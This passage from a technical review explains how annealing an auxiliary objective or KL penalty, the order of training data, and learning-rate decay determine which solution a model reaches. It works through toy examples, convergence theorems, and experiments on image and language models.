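Slow annealing therefore preserves the effect of the auxiliary objective, because even a tiny weight has enough time to move the model to the target minimum with the lowest auxiliary loss. The target gradient pushes the model back towards the line of minima but has no component along it, so it neither opposes this movement nor reverses it later.

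In real training, the accumulated weight is the sum over all steps of the learning rate times the mixture weight, so learning-rate decay reduces it. If the learning rate also falls linearly to zero over the same 10,000 steps, the sum drops by a third and about 19% of the distance remains instead of 8%.

The same behaviour holds for a large class of losses. Attouch and Cominetti (1996), in *A dynamical approach to convex minimization coupling approximation with the steepest descent method*, considered families of strictly convex losses whose single minimum moves towards a limit as a parameter shrinks, and gave conditions under which gradient flow reaches the same limit. A version suited to annealed objectives comes from Attouch, Cabot and Czarnecki (2016), in *Asymptotic behavior of nonautonomous monotone and subgradient evolution equations*. For a finite number of parameters, its main conditions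 are:

- Both losses are convex, and the target attains its minimum.
- Among the target's minima, those with the lowest auxiliary loss form a non-empty, bounded set.
- The weight $\lambda(t)$ is positive and tends to zero.

If $\int_0^\infty\lambda\,dt$ is infinite, the run converges to that set from every starting point. When the set contains a single point, as in the example, every such schedule and starting point leads to the same endpoint, the target minimum with the lowest auxiliary loss. Suppose instead that the integral is finite, the weight never rises, and the auxiliary loss has a lower bound. Then the run still converges to some minimum of the target, but the starting point can affect which one.

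A change of clock, which Cabot uses to motivate the result, shows why the integral is what counts. Measure progress by the accumulated weight $s = \int_0^t\lambda$ instead of by time. The flow becomes

$$\frac{dw}{ds} = -\nabla L_{\text{aux}}(w) - \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla L_{\text{target}}(w).$$

In this rescaled time, the auxiliary loss always has weight 1, while the target's weight grows without limit and increasingly constrains the parameters to stay at a target minimum. If the integral is infinite, rescaled time continues forever and the auxiliary loss is minimised under that constraint. If the integral is finite, rescaled time ends before that minimisation is complete.

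In the best-known special case, the auxiliary loss is $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, which penalises large parameters, and the annealed run converges to the target minimum closest to the origin. Cominetti, Peypouquet and Sorin (2008), in *Strong asymptotic convergence of evolution equations governed by maximal monotone operators*, proved this without requiring $\lambda$ to fall steadily. They note that an earlier proof for steadily falling weights had gone unnoticed and that others had since rediscovered several special cases of it. Their proof also covers any strongly convex auxiliary loss, meaning one that curves upwards in every direction. The auxiliary loss in the example is flat in $w_2$, so it is not strongly convex and needs the more general result.

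A weight of $c/t$ has an infinite integral. Weights that fall as $1/t^2$ or exponentially have finite integrals, and so does every schedule that reaches zero at a fixed step and stays there. Practical annealing is therefore always in the finite case, where the theorem implies that the starting point still has some influence on the endpoint. The exponential formula shows that this influence can be very small. In the example, the finite schedule is indistinguishable from an infinite one after 100,000 steps.

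Under a very slow schedule, the endpoint does not depend on the starting point, but it still depends on the auxiliary objective. Every starting point leads to $(1,2)$, so runs with different random seeds would agree, whereas a fixed-objective run from the origin ends at $(1.5,1.5)$. In the four-step reconstruction of Hubinger's argument, this is how the scheme's optima can all become optima of the target while the auxiliary objective still determines which of them training reaches.

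How slowly the weight must fall to select a minimum depends on the optimiser. *An asymptotic viscosity selection result for the regularized Newton dynamic* (Abbas, 2015) finds a similar division between slowly and quickly falling weights for a method that also uses the curvature of the loss. With momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, the weight can fall faster and still select a minimum. *Accelerated gradient methods with strong convergence to the minimum norm minimizer* (Attouch, Chbani and Riahi, 2022) proves that an idealised momentum method reaches the minimum closest to the origin even when the weight on $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ falls as $1/t^2$. The method in effect moves through time faster as training goes on, so the integral of the weight is infinite in this rescaled time even though it is finite in ordinary time.

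An optimiser that takes larger steps in some directions also changes which solution counts as "nearest". If every step in $w_2$ were four times as large, training on the target alone would end at $(0.6, 2.4)$ instead of $(1.5,1.5)$. The slowly annealed run would still end at $(1,2)$, so in this respect the auxiliary objective makes the endpoint more predictable.

### Annealing away a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning for language models, the usual auxiliary term is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The target is now reward and the auxiliary is closeness to a model that already exists, which reverses the roles in Hubinger's scheme. For a single prompt with a finite list of possible answers $y$, training maximises

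$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \lambda\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the model's probability of giving answer $y$ and $r(y)$ is its reward. The best policy (the best set of probabilities) has a closed form:

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\lambda\big), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y)/\lambda\big).$$

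We can check this by solving the formula for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into $J$, which gives $\lambda\log Z - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\lambda$, so the optimum is unique for every positive $\lambda$.

Suppose three answers have reference probabilities $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$ and rewards $(1, 1, 0)$. The first two answers are correct, and the reference model gives the first twice the probability of the second.

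| $\lambda$ | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.657 | 0.328 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Limit 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the wrong answer's probability also goes to zero, but the two correct answers keep their 2:1 ratio at every positive $\lambda$ and in the limit. With $\lambda = 0$ from the start, any split between the correct answers earns the same reward. Annealing the penalty therefore selects one of infinitely many optima, the one that preserves the reference model's ratio between the correct answers.

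A reward-only run can end elsewhere even if it begins at the reference model. Suppose the model computes its probabilities as $\pi_i = e^{\theta_i}/\sum_j e^{\theta_j}$ and training adjusts each $\theta_i$ directly. Gradient flow on the expected reward then gives

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} = \pi_1\pi_3, \qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt} = \pi_2\pi_3.$$

The first answer is more likely, so its parameter grows faster and its lead widens. The quantity $e^{-\theta_1} - e^{-\theta_2}$ stays constant along the flow, so we can calculate the split exactly. When the wrong answer's probability has fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers has risen from 2:1 to about 4:1. At 0.1% it is about 10:1, and in the limit the first answer has all the probability. Both methods reach maximum reward, but only the annealed penalty leaves the second correct answer with nonzero probability.

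How close a real run gets to the 2:1 split again depends on the accumulated weight. Once the wrong answer has nearly vanished, only the KL penalty acts on the split. Close to 2:1, the remaining discrepancy shrinks at a rate of about $\tfrac49\lambda$. If the penalty disappears too early, the split stays where it was at that point.

The reference model's relative probabilities persist in the limit only among answers with exactly equal reward. If the second answer had a reward of 0.99 instead of 1, the optimal ratio would be 2.2:1 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and about 44,000:1 at $\lambda = 0.001$. Exact ties are common when the reward only measures correctness, because answers can differ in style, length and method and still get the same reward. A reward that also scored these differences finely would produce fewer ties, so the reference model would have less influence on the limit.

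### Separate valleys and hysteresis

In the examples so far, the target's minima were connected, so a weak push could move the model from one to another. Minima can also lie in separate valleys with a hill between them. Take one parameter $x$ and the target loss

$$f(x) = \tfrac14(x^2-1)^2 - 0.1x.$$

The main loss has a valley on each side of a hilltop near $x = -0.10$. The right-hand valley has its minimum at $x \approx 1.05$, where the loss is about 0.20 lower than at the left-hand minimum, $x \approx -0.95$. The auxiliary loss is $x$, so adding $\lambda x$ with $\lambda > 0$ lowers the total loss where $x$ is negative and raises it where $x$ is positive.

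The run starts at $x = 0$. On the target alone, the slope at that point is $-0.1$, so the run moves right and reaches the better minimum at 1.05. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the slope at zero is $+0.5$ and the right-hand minimum no longer exists, so the run moves left and settles at $-1.19$. As $\lambda$ falls slowly to zero, the left-hand minimum moves smoothly from $-1.19$ to $-0.95$, and the run follows it. The right-hand minimum reappears as $\lambda$ falls and becomes the deeper one once $\lambda$ drops below 0.1, but the hill between the two minima keeps the run from reaching it.

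The annealed run has converged on the target loss but ends with a worse value of it than the fixed-objective run. Further training on the target won't help, because the slope at $-0.95$ is zero, and neither will slower annealing. The endpoint depends on whether the run has crossed the hilltop by the time the tilt disappears. With an abrupt switch, crossing takes only about 0.18 units of time, or 18 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. If the tilt is removed before then, the run rolls back to the right. If it is removed later, the run stays on the left.

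This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on the history of a control setting as well as on its current value. It shows up clearly when a run begins in the right-hand valley and the tilt slowly rises and then falls:

| Stage | $\lambda$ | Where the run rests |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1.05 |
| Rising | 0.4 | 0.79 |
| Rising | 0.6 | −1.19 |
| Falling | 0.4 | −1.13 |
| Falling | 0 | −0.95 |

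At $\lambda = 0.4$ the run can be in either the left-hand or the right-hand valley, depending on the earlier values of $\lambda$. A run in the right-hand valley moves to the left-hand one when $\lambda$ passes 0.485, because the right-hand valley vanishes there. It moves back only if $\lambda$ falls below $-0.285$, where the left-hand valley vanishes. Returning $\lambda$ to zero therefore restores the original loss but leaves the run in the left-hand valley.

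The two mechanisms respond differently to the size of the auxiliary weight. On a connected set of minima, any positive weight has an effect if it lasts long enough. With separate valleys, a run that has settled in the right-hand one returns to 1.05 after any slow tilt below 0.485, however long the tilt lasts. Above that threshold, even a brief tilt can move it permanently. Researchers who test a weak auxiliary objective may therefore see no lasting effect and have little basis for predicting what a stronger one would do.

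### Escaping with noise

Random noise allows a run to climb hills as well as descend them. Simulated annealing, an optimisation method modelled on the cooling of metals, makes random moves that are frequent and large at high temperature and rarely go uphill at low temperature. If the temperature $T$ falls slowly enough, the starting valley stops mattering. Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, gave the exact condition. Let $d^*$ be the greatest depth of any valley that doesn't contain a best minimum, where depth is the climb needed to escape to somewhere better. The probability of being at a best minimum tends to 1 if and only if

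$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \exp\!\big(-d^*/T(t)\big) = \infty.$$

The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the condition in terms of repeated escape attempts. An attempt at time $t$ succeeds with probability roughly $\exp(-d^*/T(t))$. If these probabilities sum to infinity, infinitely many attempts succeed, so the run can't stay trapped forever. With temperature $T(t) = c/\log(1+t)$, each probability becomes $(1+t)^{-d^*/c}$, and the sum is infinite exactly when $c \ge d^*$.

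For schedules of this form, reaching a given temperature takes about $\exp(c/T)$ steps, so halving the final temperature squares the length of the run. In the two-valley example, the left-hand valley is 0.158 deep. If one unit of time counts as one step, cooling to $T = 0.04$ takes about 50 steps. If the valley were ten times deeper, it would take about $10^{17}$. Cooling any faster loses the guarantee, although it may still do well in practice.

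Gradient descent on random batches is noisy too, but its noise doesn't meet these conditions. Its strength scales with the learning rate, which developers usually reduce far faster than logarithmically. It also disappears wherever the model fits every training example perfectly, because every example's gradient is then zero. Hajek's theorem also guarantees only that the run reaches the set of best minima. On the two-parameter target loss, the best minima form a line, so even noise that met the theorem's conditions would not determine whether the run ends at $(1.5,1.5)$, $(2,1)$ or $(1,2)$.

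### Assumptions that fail for neural networks

The most serious gap is that the selection theorem relies on convexity, and the loss of a network with more than one layer is generally not convex in its parameters. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of the projection picture holds without convexity. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by a fixed power $c^r$. A simple layered ReLU network without constant (bias) terms has this property, with $r$ equal to the number of layers.

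For such networks, they prove that training in stages with a very weak penalty on moving the parameters still amounts to a series of projections. If a stage is solved exactly, it moves the parameters to a nearest point that classifies the current task with a margin. But the sets of solutions are no longer convex, so two points can be equally near. Two runs that begin a stage arbitrarily close together can therefore reach distant solutions, and may have little in common afterward.

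Repeating the tasks may no longer lead to a joint solution either. Schliserman and colleagues construct a failure with just four parameters and two tasks of one example each. The model's output is

$$(u_1^2 - v_1^2)\,x_1 + (u_2^2 - v_2^2)\,x_2.$$

The two inputs are close to $(\tfrac19, 1)$ and $(\tfrac19, -1)$, and both belong to the positive class. Solving both tasks requires a large $u_1$ because the inputs' second coordinates have opposite signs. But the smallest parameter change that solves either task alone is to $u_2$ and $v_2$. Starting from zero, alternating between the tasks changes only those two parameters, so the model always stays at least 2 units from any joint solution. Exact minimisation over both tasks together would find a joint solution. Repeating the stages can slowly replace joint training in the linear model, but not here.

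Schliserman and colleagues prove that cycling through the tasks still converges to a joint solution, at an exponential rate, if the network is smooth enough and starts close enough to parameters that solve every task. They suggest that this may describe the fine-tuning of large pretrained models, which often perform well on new tasks from the start. But the distance within which the proof guarantees convergence can be tiny. For two tasks and large parameters, it shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the parameters' overall size if the other constants stay fixed. The convergence rate also tends to worsen with depth, because deeper networks' outputs are usually much more sensitive to their parameters.

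Another assumption is that the target reaches its minimum at finite parameters. The cross-entropy loss used for language models has no such minimum when the model can fit every example, because larger parameters keep making the correct answers more certain and lowering the loss. In the reward-only run of the three-answer example, $\theta_1$ likewise grows forever. In such runs, the direction of the parameters can converge even though the parameters themselves do not. When training stops, the model may still behave very differently from how it would in the limit.

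The theory also assumes that the training force is the slope of a fixed loss. In a game between two players, each following its own gradient, the combined force can push the parameters around in circles. Cominetti and colleagues study a rotation around the point $(1,1)$ with an auxiliary pull towards the origin. They switch the pull on and off, making it weaker each time, so that its strength tends to zero but its integral over time is infinite. The parameters keep circling and never converge. They also prove that the parameters do converge if the ups and downs in the pull's strength add up to a finite total, as they do when the pull only weakens. The proof requires the rest of the force to stay the same throughout training, so it doesn't cover imitative amplification, where the target moves.

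## Controlled experiments on order and learning-rate decay

Theorems on annealed objectives assume convex losses and very long training, and real runs have neither. Researchers can instead train networks by different routes to the same final loss and compare the results. Between 2017 and 2021, such experiments found that early training could have lasting effects, mostly in small networks. Language-model experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that these effects depend heavily on learning-rate decay.

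### Early experiments, 2017 to 2021

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, came close to annealing an auxiliary objective by switching weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, on or off partway through training. The networks learned to classify small photographs from CIFAR-10 over 200 epochs (passes through the training data). Removing the penalty after about 100 epochs left test error at around 5%, the same as keeping it throughout. Adding it only after 50 epochs gave a test error of 7%, no better than never using it, even though that run ended with the same loss as one that had used the penalty from the start.

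An early penalty therefore improved the final model even though the final loss no longer included it. The overall size of the parameters changed noticeably after the switch, so they weren't stuck. They moved to a different solution that classified new images equally well.

Learning-rate decay complicates the comparison. The rate fell by 3% per epoch, so about 78% of the run's total learning rate, summed over epochs, came before epoch 50, and a penalty added then could act only through the remaining 22% or so. The results were similar when the learning rate fell in a few large steps. With a constant learning rate, the network didn't converge, so that test was inconclusive.

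In an earlier paper, *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2017), Achille, Rovere and Soatto changed the data instead of the loss. They trained a network on blurred CIFAR-10 images and then on sharp ones for 160 epochs, as many sharp epochs as the control run had. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high. They call this early window a critical period, after the stage in an animal's development when poor vision can do permanent damage. The effect also appeared at a constant learning rate, though over a longer timescale, so learning-rate decay can't fully explain it.

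Networks first trained on upside-down images or scrambled labels soon recovered, and pure noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns that images contain no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. Later, *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in networks whose output is a linear function of the input, so critical periods don't require a complicated model.

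A warm start is training that begins from an existing model's parameters instead of random ones. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained networks to convergence on half of a dataset, then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on all of it from the start. Both fitted the training data equally well, but the warm-started ones did worse on new images:

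| CIFAR-10 model and optimiser | From scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (a deep image network), plain gradient descent | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, plain gradient descent | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Logistic regression's small gap fits the theory because its loss is convex. The ResNets lost several points even though the second phase included all the first-phase data. Some learning rates and batch sizes closed the gap, but those runs took as long as training from scratch and largely erased the effect of the first phase, leaving final parameters that had little correlation with the first-phase ones.

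These experiments used constant learning rates and no data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the images). *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) added augmentation and still found a gap. Ash and Adams's remedy of shrinking the parameters and adding a little noise before the second phase narrowed the gap.

Pretraining can do similar harm in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) compared transformers trained only on Python code with ones pretrained on ordinary text first. Pretraining helped when little code was available. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as adding about 1,000 times that amount of code. But when code was plentiful, the smallest pretrained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even on 10 or 100 times the data that a from-scratch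 model needed to come close to its best performance, an effect the researchers call ossification. They did little to tune the fine-tuning settings, and they warn that better settings might remove the effect and that large models might behave differently.

Later studies don't show a general penalty for pretraining. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) found that more pretraining lowered the loss after fine-tuning on every dataset tested except a cat genome. The pretraining learning-rate schedule seems to matter. Yano et al. (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters and got better results after SFT when they kept the learning rate constant during pretraining. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) found that fine-tuning reduced performance on tasks outside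 the fine-tuning data more in models that had been pretrained longer.

### One corpus, two conventions

Chen's 2026 experiment isolates the learning rate more cleanly. It splits competition mathematics problems with whole-number answers into two halves of 864. Half A gives the normal answers, and half B adds one to every answer. The halves share no problems, and nothing in a prompt indicates which convention applies, so a model trained on both has no basis for choosing a convention on a new problem.

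The model is Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Training is SFT on 16 examples per step for 324 steps, which covers each half three times. The ten orderings differ in how finely they mix the halves:

- One ordering mixes A and B examples within every batch.
- Another uses batches drawn entirely from A or entirely from B, in random order.
- Seven orderings alternate between A and B in blocks of 1, 3, 6, 9, 18, 27 or 54 steps.
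- The fully blocked ordering trains on all of A for 162 steps, then all of B for 162.

Chen trained every ordering with three seeds under a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero, and again at a constant rate. Each finished model answered 200 new problems four times, and Chen marked every answer against both conventions. The two accuracies add up to total accuracy, and B's share of that total shows which convention the model follows more often.

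### The averaging argument

As in the earlier linear example, switching between the halves every few small steps is nearly the same as training on both at once. In the limit of very small steps and very fast alternation, the run follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\nabla\big[\tfrac12 L_A(\theta) + \tfrac12 L_B(\theta)\big],$$

whatever the order. The lowest average loss on a new problem comes from giving each convention half the probability. Every finely mixed ordering should therefore produce a model that effectively flips a coin.

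With longer blocks, the run swings around this average path. Chen derives an approximate limit on how far from the average path it can end. Suppose each half supplies half the data and training stops after a whole number of A–B cycles. Then, to first order,

$$\|\theta(T)-\bar\theta(T)\| \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\tau\,\sup_t\|w(t)\|, \qquad w(t) = \Phi(T,t)\,\eta(t)\,\Delta(t).$$

Here $\theta(T)$ is the endpoint of the run and $\bar\theta(T)$ is the endpoint of the average path. The cycle length $\tau$ is the arrangement factor, since it depends only on the order of the data. The schedule factor is the largest value of $w(t)$, which measures how strongly a push at step $t$ affects the endpoint. $w(t)$ combines the learning rate $\eta(t)$, the difference $\Delta(t)$ between the two halves' gradients, and a term $\Phi(T,t)$ for how much of the push remains at the end.

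The cycle length appears because every A block puts the run ahead on A until the next B block cancels the lead. When A and B have equal shares, the lead is at most a quarter of a cycle. These leads would cancel exactly if pushes in every part of the run counted equally, so they leave a net effect only because $w(t)$ changes during training. If $w(t)$ rises and falls only once, the rise and fall add up to at most twice its largest value.

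With a constant learning rate, the last steps are full-sized and no later training can undo them. With decay to zero, the large early steps have time to fade, and the late steps, which have little time to fade, are small. An example is a quadratic loss with curvature 1, trained for 10,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.01 and the same gradient difference throughout. At a constant rate, $w(t)$ is largest at the final step. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, $w(t)$ peaks about 1,000 steps before the end, at only 6% of that value, so the bound on order effects is 16 times lower.

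The bound doesn't predict the size of the effect, and Chen uses it only for the effect's direction. It also gives no guarantee for fully blocked training, where one cycle lasts the entire run.

### What changed with the learning rate

B's share of total accuracy, averaged over three seeds, was as follows:

| Ordering | Cosine decay | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed within batches | 0.41 | 0.36 |
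| Blocks of 1 step | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Blocks of 3 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Blocks of 6 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Blocks of 9 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Blocks of 18 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Blocks of 27 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Pure batches, random order | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| Blocks of 54 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| All of A, then all of B | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Without the 54-step blocks and fully blocked training, the orderings span a range of 0.042 with cosine decay and 0.222 at a constant rate. At the constant rate, B's share rises almost steadily with block length, as expected from the bound. All the alternating runs end on a B block. With three seeds per ordering, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.07 or more between two orderings, so the cosine results don't rule out a smaller effect of order under decay.

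Fully blocked training gave nearly the same result under both schedules. Each of its stages had its own learning-rate schedule, so under cosine decay the rate returned to its full value when the B stage began. Reversing the stages moved B's share from 0.87 to 0.03, so the last stage determined which convention the model used.

The orderings changed which convention the model preferred much more than its ability to solve the problems. Across 12 cosine-trained settings, including models trained on only one half, B's share ranged from 0.04 to 0.87, while total accuracy varied by less than 10% of its average. A model with mixed training and one with fully blocked training both solved 386 of the same problem instances, but favoured different conventions on 48% of them. Order would therefore have a large measured effect on a benchmark that accepted only B's answers, but almost none on one that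 accepted either convention.

In a second corpus, half the answers were numerals and half were spelled-out numbers. When Chen added a marker to each prompt showing which form to use, the difference between mixed and blocked training almost disappeared. Order had affected a choice that the data didn't determine, much as the three schedules in the two-parameter linear example led to different predictions only on an input the target data didn't constrain.

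### Failed predictions and a second model

Three of Chen's own predictions failed:

- **Pure batches.** If conflicting gradients cancelled mainly within a batch, pure batches in random order should act like blocked training. Under cosine decay they acted like mixed batches, with only 3% of the effect of blocking.
- **Optimiser memory.** Adam averages gradients over roughly the last ten steps, so the effect of order should have appeared at blocks of about ten steps. Under cosine decay it stayed flat up to 27.
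- **A symmetrical order.** Numerical theory suggested that training on half of A, then B, then the rest of A would come closer to joint training than A then B. In a linear model it was typically almost four times further away.

The first two failures are consistent with the averaging argument, and Chen concedes that they could have been predicted from it. A more direct test changed the proportions of the data. When A supplied two-thirds of the examples instead of half, B's share in mixed training fell from 0.45 to 0.31, close to the predicted drop from 0.50 to 0.33.

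Another control kept the order of examples identical and changed only the learning-rate schedule, restarting the cosine curve and the optimiser's memory halfway through. With 27-step blocks, B's share fell from 0.41 to 0.29 while total accuracy stayed about the same. The learning-rate schedule can therefore change a model's behaviour even when the sequence of objectives is the same. Chen has no explanation for why B's share fell rather than rose.

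The results only partly replicated on Qwen3-8B-Base, a second open model. With cosine decay, the nine mixed or alternating orderings again clustered, at 0.42 to 0.48, and fully blocked training was much higher, at 0.89. The spread within the cluster failed the test Chen had set in advance, but the original model's spread would have failed it too. Ending the 54-step alternation on A instead of B had shifted the first model's preference towards A, but not the second's. The contrast between constant and decaying learning rates has still been shown in only one model, on one artificial corpus.

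### Curricula in pretraining

Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found a similar pattern in a more realistic setting. They pretrained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality. Sorting clearly beat shuffling at a constant learning rate, but its advantage shrank under standard decay, which made the steps small just as the sorted runs reached the best data.

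Decaying the learning rate less restored the benefit, as did keeping it constant and averaging the parameters of the last few checkpoints. Together, these changes raised the average benchmark score by 1.64% over shuffling.

Chen's explanation is that decay itself works like averaging. *WSM*, a method for pretraining without decay, supports this by showing how weighted averages of checkpoints can imitate cosine and linear decay. Decay reduced the influence of the latest data in both experiments, although Chen measured which of two equally common conventions a model preferred, while Luo and colleagues measured how much a model gained from putting better data last.

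*Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measures a finished model's loss on each batch of its training data, in the order the model saw them. If the learning rate falls in large steps, the lowest loss can be on batches from well before the end, so the data a model saw last isn't necessarily the data that influenced it most.

Developers have good reasons to keep learning-rate decay, however. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) found in *Straight to Zero* that a linear fall to zero consistently gave the lowest loss when the amount of data suited the model's size. Small final steps reduce the random error from estimating gradients on small batches. Developers therefore need to decide when to start the decay relative to the change of objective.

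### When the target data should arrive

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) tests this in more than 250 runs. In the main experiments, a 630-million-parameter model had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text. It then trained on another 21 billion tokens, a fixed share of which were mathematical text. The aim was the lowest final loss on mathematics. The schedules either saved all the mathematics for the end or introduced it earlier, mixed with web text.

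Introducing mathematics earlier worked better when the learning rate fell throughout the extra training, but saving it for a mathematics-only final phase worked better when the learning rate stayed constant. Both results held at all three mathematics budgets.

The theoretical model in the same study explains the reversal. Consider something that only the mathematical data can teach. The starting error contributes to the final loss in proportion to

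$$\exp(-2hR), \qquad R = \int_0^T \eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt,$$

where $h$ is the curvature of the mathematics loss in that direction and $\gamma(t)$ is the share of mathematics in the batch. At a constant learning rate, $R$ depends only on the total amount of mathematics. Putting it last then has the advantage of removing more of the noise that built up earlier. With decay, mathematics seen earlier gets larger steps. Suppose it makes up 10% of the data and the learning rate falls linearly to zero. Spreading it evenly through the run gives it ten times as much accumulated learning rate as saving it for the end.

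Other runs kept the data schedule fixed and varied when the decay began. In all 19 comparisons, keeping the learning rate high when mathematics first appeared and lowering it later worked best. For the 630-million-parameter model, the best decay covered the last 40% of the mathematics phase after an abrupt switch, or the last 20% when the share of mathematics rose gradually. Both beat a constant rate and a decay that began when mathematics first appeared.

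The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), on small language models, describes a simpler comparison. Adding more curated data in the last tenth of training helped when the learning rate stayed high until then, but slightly hurt under cosine decay. The developers suspect that the learning rate under cosine decay was too low by then for the model to adapt. This is plausible because, although both schedules fell to a tenth of the peak rate, the cosine schedule averages only 11% of the peak over the last tenth of training, compared with 55% for a linear fall that starts at that point. The developers plan to test this explanation.

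### Annealing the objective and the learning rate together

The results suggest a risk in annealing the auxiliary objective's weight and the learning rate together, because the steps in the last phase may be too small to correct parameters that the auxiliary objective moved away from the target. This is an inference, since the pretraining studies changed the data mixture and measured performance on the new data, not how much of an earlier objective's effect remained.

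The target loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$ from the earlier examples shows how large the problem could be. Suppose an auxiliary objective has moved $\theta$ away from 0, and its weight then drops to zero partway through a 10,000-step run with a peak learning rate of 0.01. Depending on the learning-rate schedule, the share of that displacement left at the end is:

| Auxiliary weight reaches zero after | Constant rate | Linear decay to zero | Cosine decay to zero |
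|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 steps | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 8,000 steps | under 0.01% | 14% | 52% |
| 9,000 steps | under 0.01% | 61% | 92% |

A run that spends its last 1,000 steps on the target alone can therefore keep most of the auxiliary objective's effect. In this example, the effect remains only because the learning rate is too low for training on the target to remove it.

If the auxiliary loss's weight and the learning rate fall at the same time, the run never trains on the target loss alone. With auxiliary loss $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$ and a weight that falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the whole run, $\theta$ ends about 0.01 from the target's minimum if the learning rate is constant, and about 0.10 away if the learning rate also falls linearly to zero.

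A control that Chen had to discard points in the same direction. The model trained on all of A and then all of B under a single cosine schedule, so the learning rate never returned to a high value for the B stage. In the one seed reported in detail, the model retained more of A's convention than when the B stage had its own schedule (0.22 accuracy instead of 0.08) but learned less of B's (0.22 instead of 0.45). Total accuracy also fell, which broke a condition Chen had set in advance for comparing the two, so this is only weak evidence.

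Decay can also reduce an auxiliary objective's influence on a connected set of target minima by lowering the auxiliary's accumulated weight. Joint annealing therefore weakens the auxiliary's late influence but makes its early influence harder to correct.

A safer schedule would finish annealing the objective while the learning rate is still high, train on the target objective alone for a while, and then begin the decay. Even that might not remove every effect, because the critical-period results show that some early damage survives long training at a constant learning rate.

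A direct test would vary the objective schedule and the learning-rate schedule separately, keeping the auxiliary objective and the number of steps trained only on the target objective the same. Golatkar and colleagues came closest by removing an auxiliary loss under more than one learning-rate schedule, but their runs with a constant learning rate didn't converge. Researchers who vary when alignment data enters pretraining also need to separate the two schedules, because moving the data changes the learning rate at which the model trains on it.

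## Loss-landscape evidence: what low-loss paths between models show

An annealed run and a fixed-objective run almost never end with identical parameters, and the distance between their parameters is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. A more informative check is to average the parameters in varying proportions and measure the loss of each average. If the loss stays low throughout, the models lie in one low-loss region, but if it rises in the middle, a ridge of higher loss separates them. A ridge can be good evidence that the two runs learned different things, but consistently low loss is much weaker evidence that they learned the same thing.

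### The loss barrier

Take two trained models with the same architecture and parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Each point on the straight line between them is a weighted average of their parameters:

$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds what the two ends would lead one to expect:

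$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\theta(\alpha)) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_A) - \alpha L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

Researchers build the models in between by averaging the two models' weights, without further training. They test each one on the same data and take the highest excess as the barrier. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026), for example, tests averages of image models at intervals of 0.1. When the barrier is close to zero, the two models are linearly mode connected.

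Papers define the barrier slightly differently. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) use the formula above in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, while *BUMP* (2026) subtracts the plain average of the two end losses. The definitions agree when the end losses are equal. If the end losses are 2.0 and 2.4 and the loss rises linearly between them, the first definition gives a barrier of zero and the second gives 0.2. Under the second definition, an annealed run that finishes with a slightly worse target loss could therefore appear to have a barrier even if the loss has no peak between the two models.

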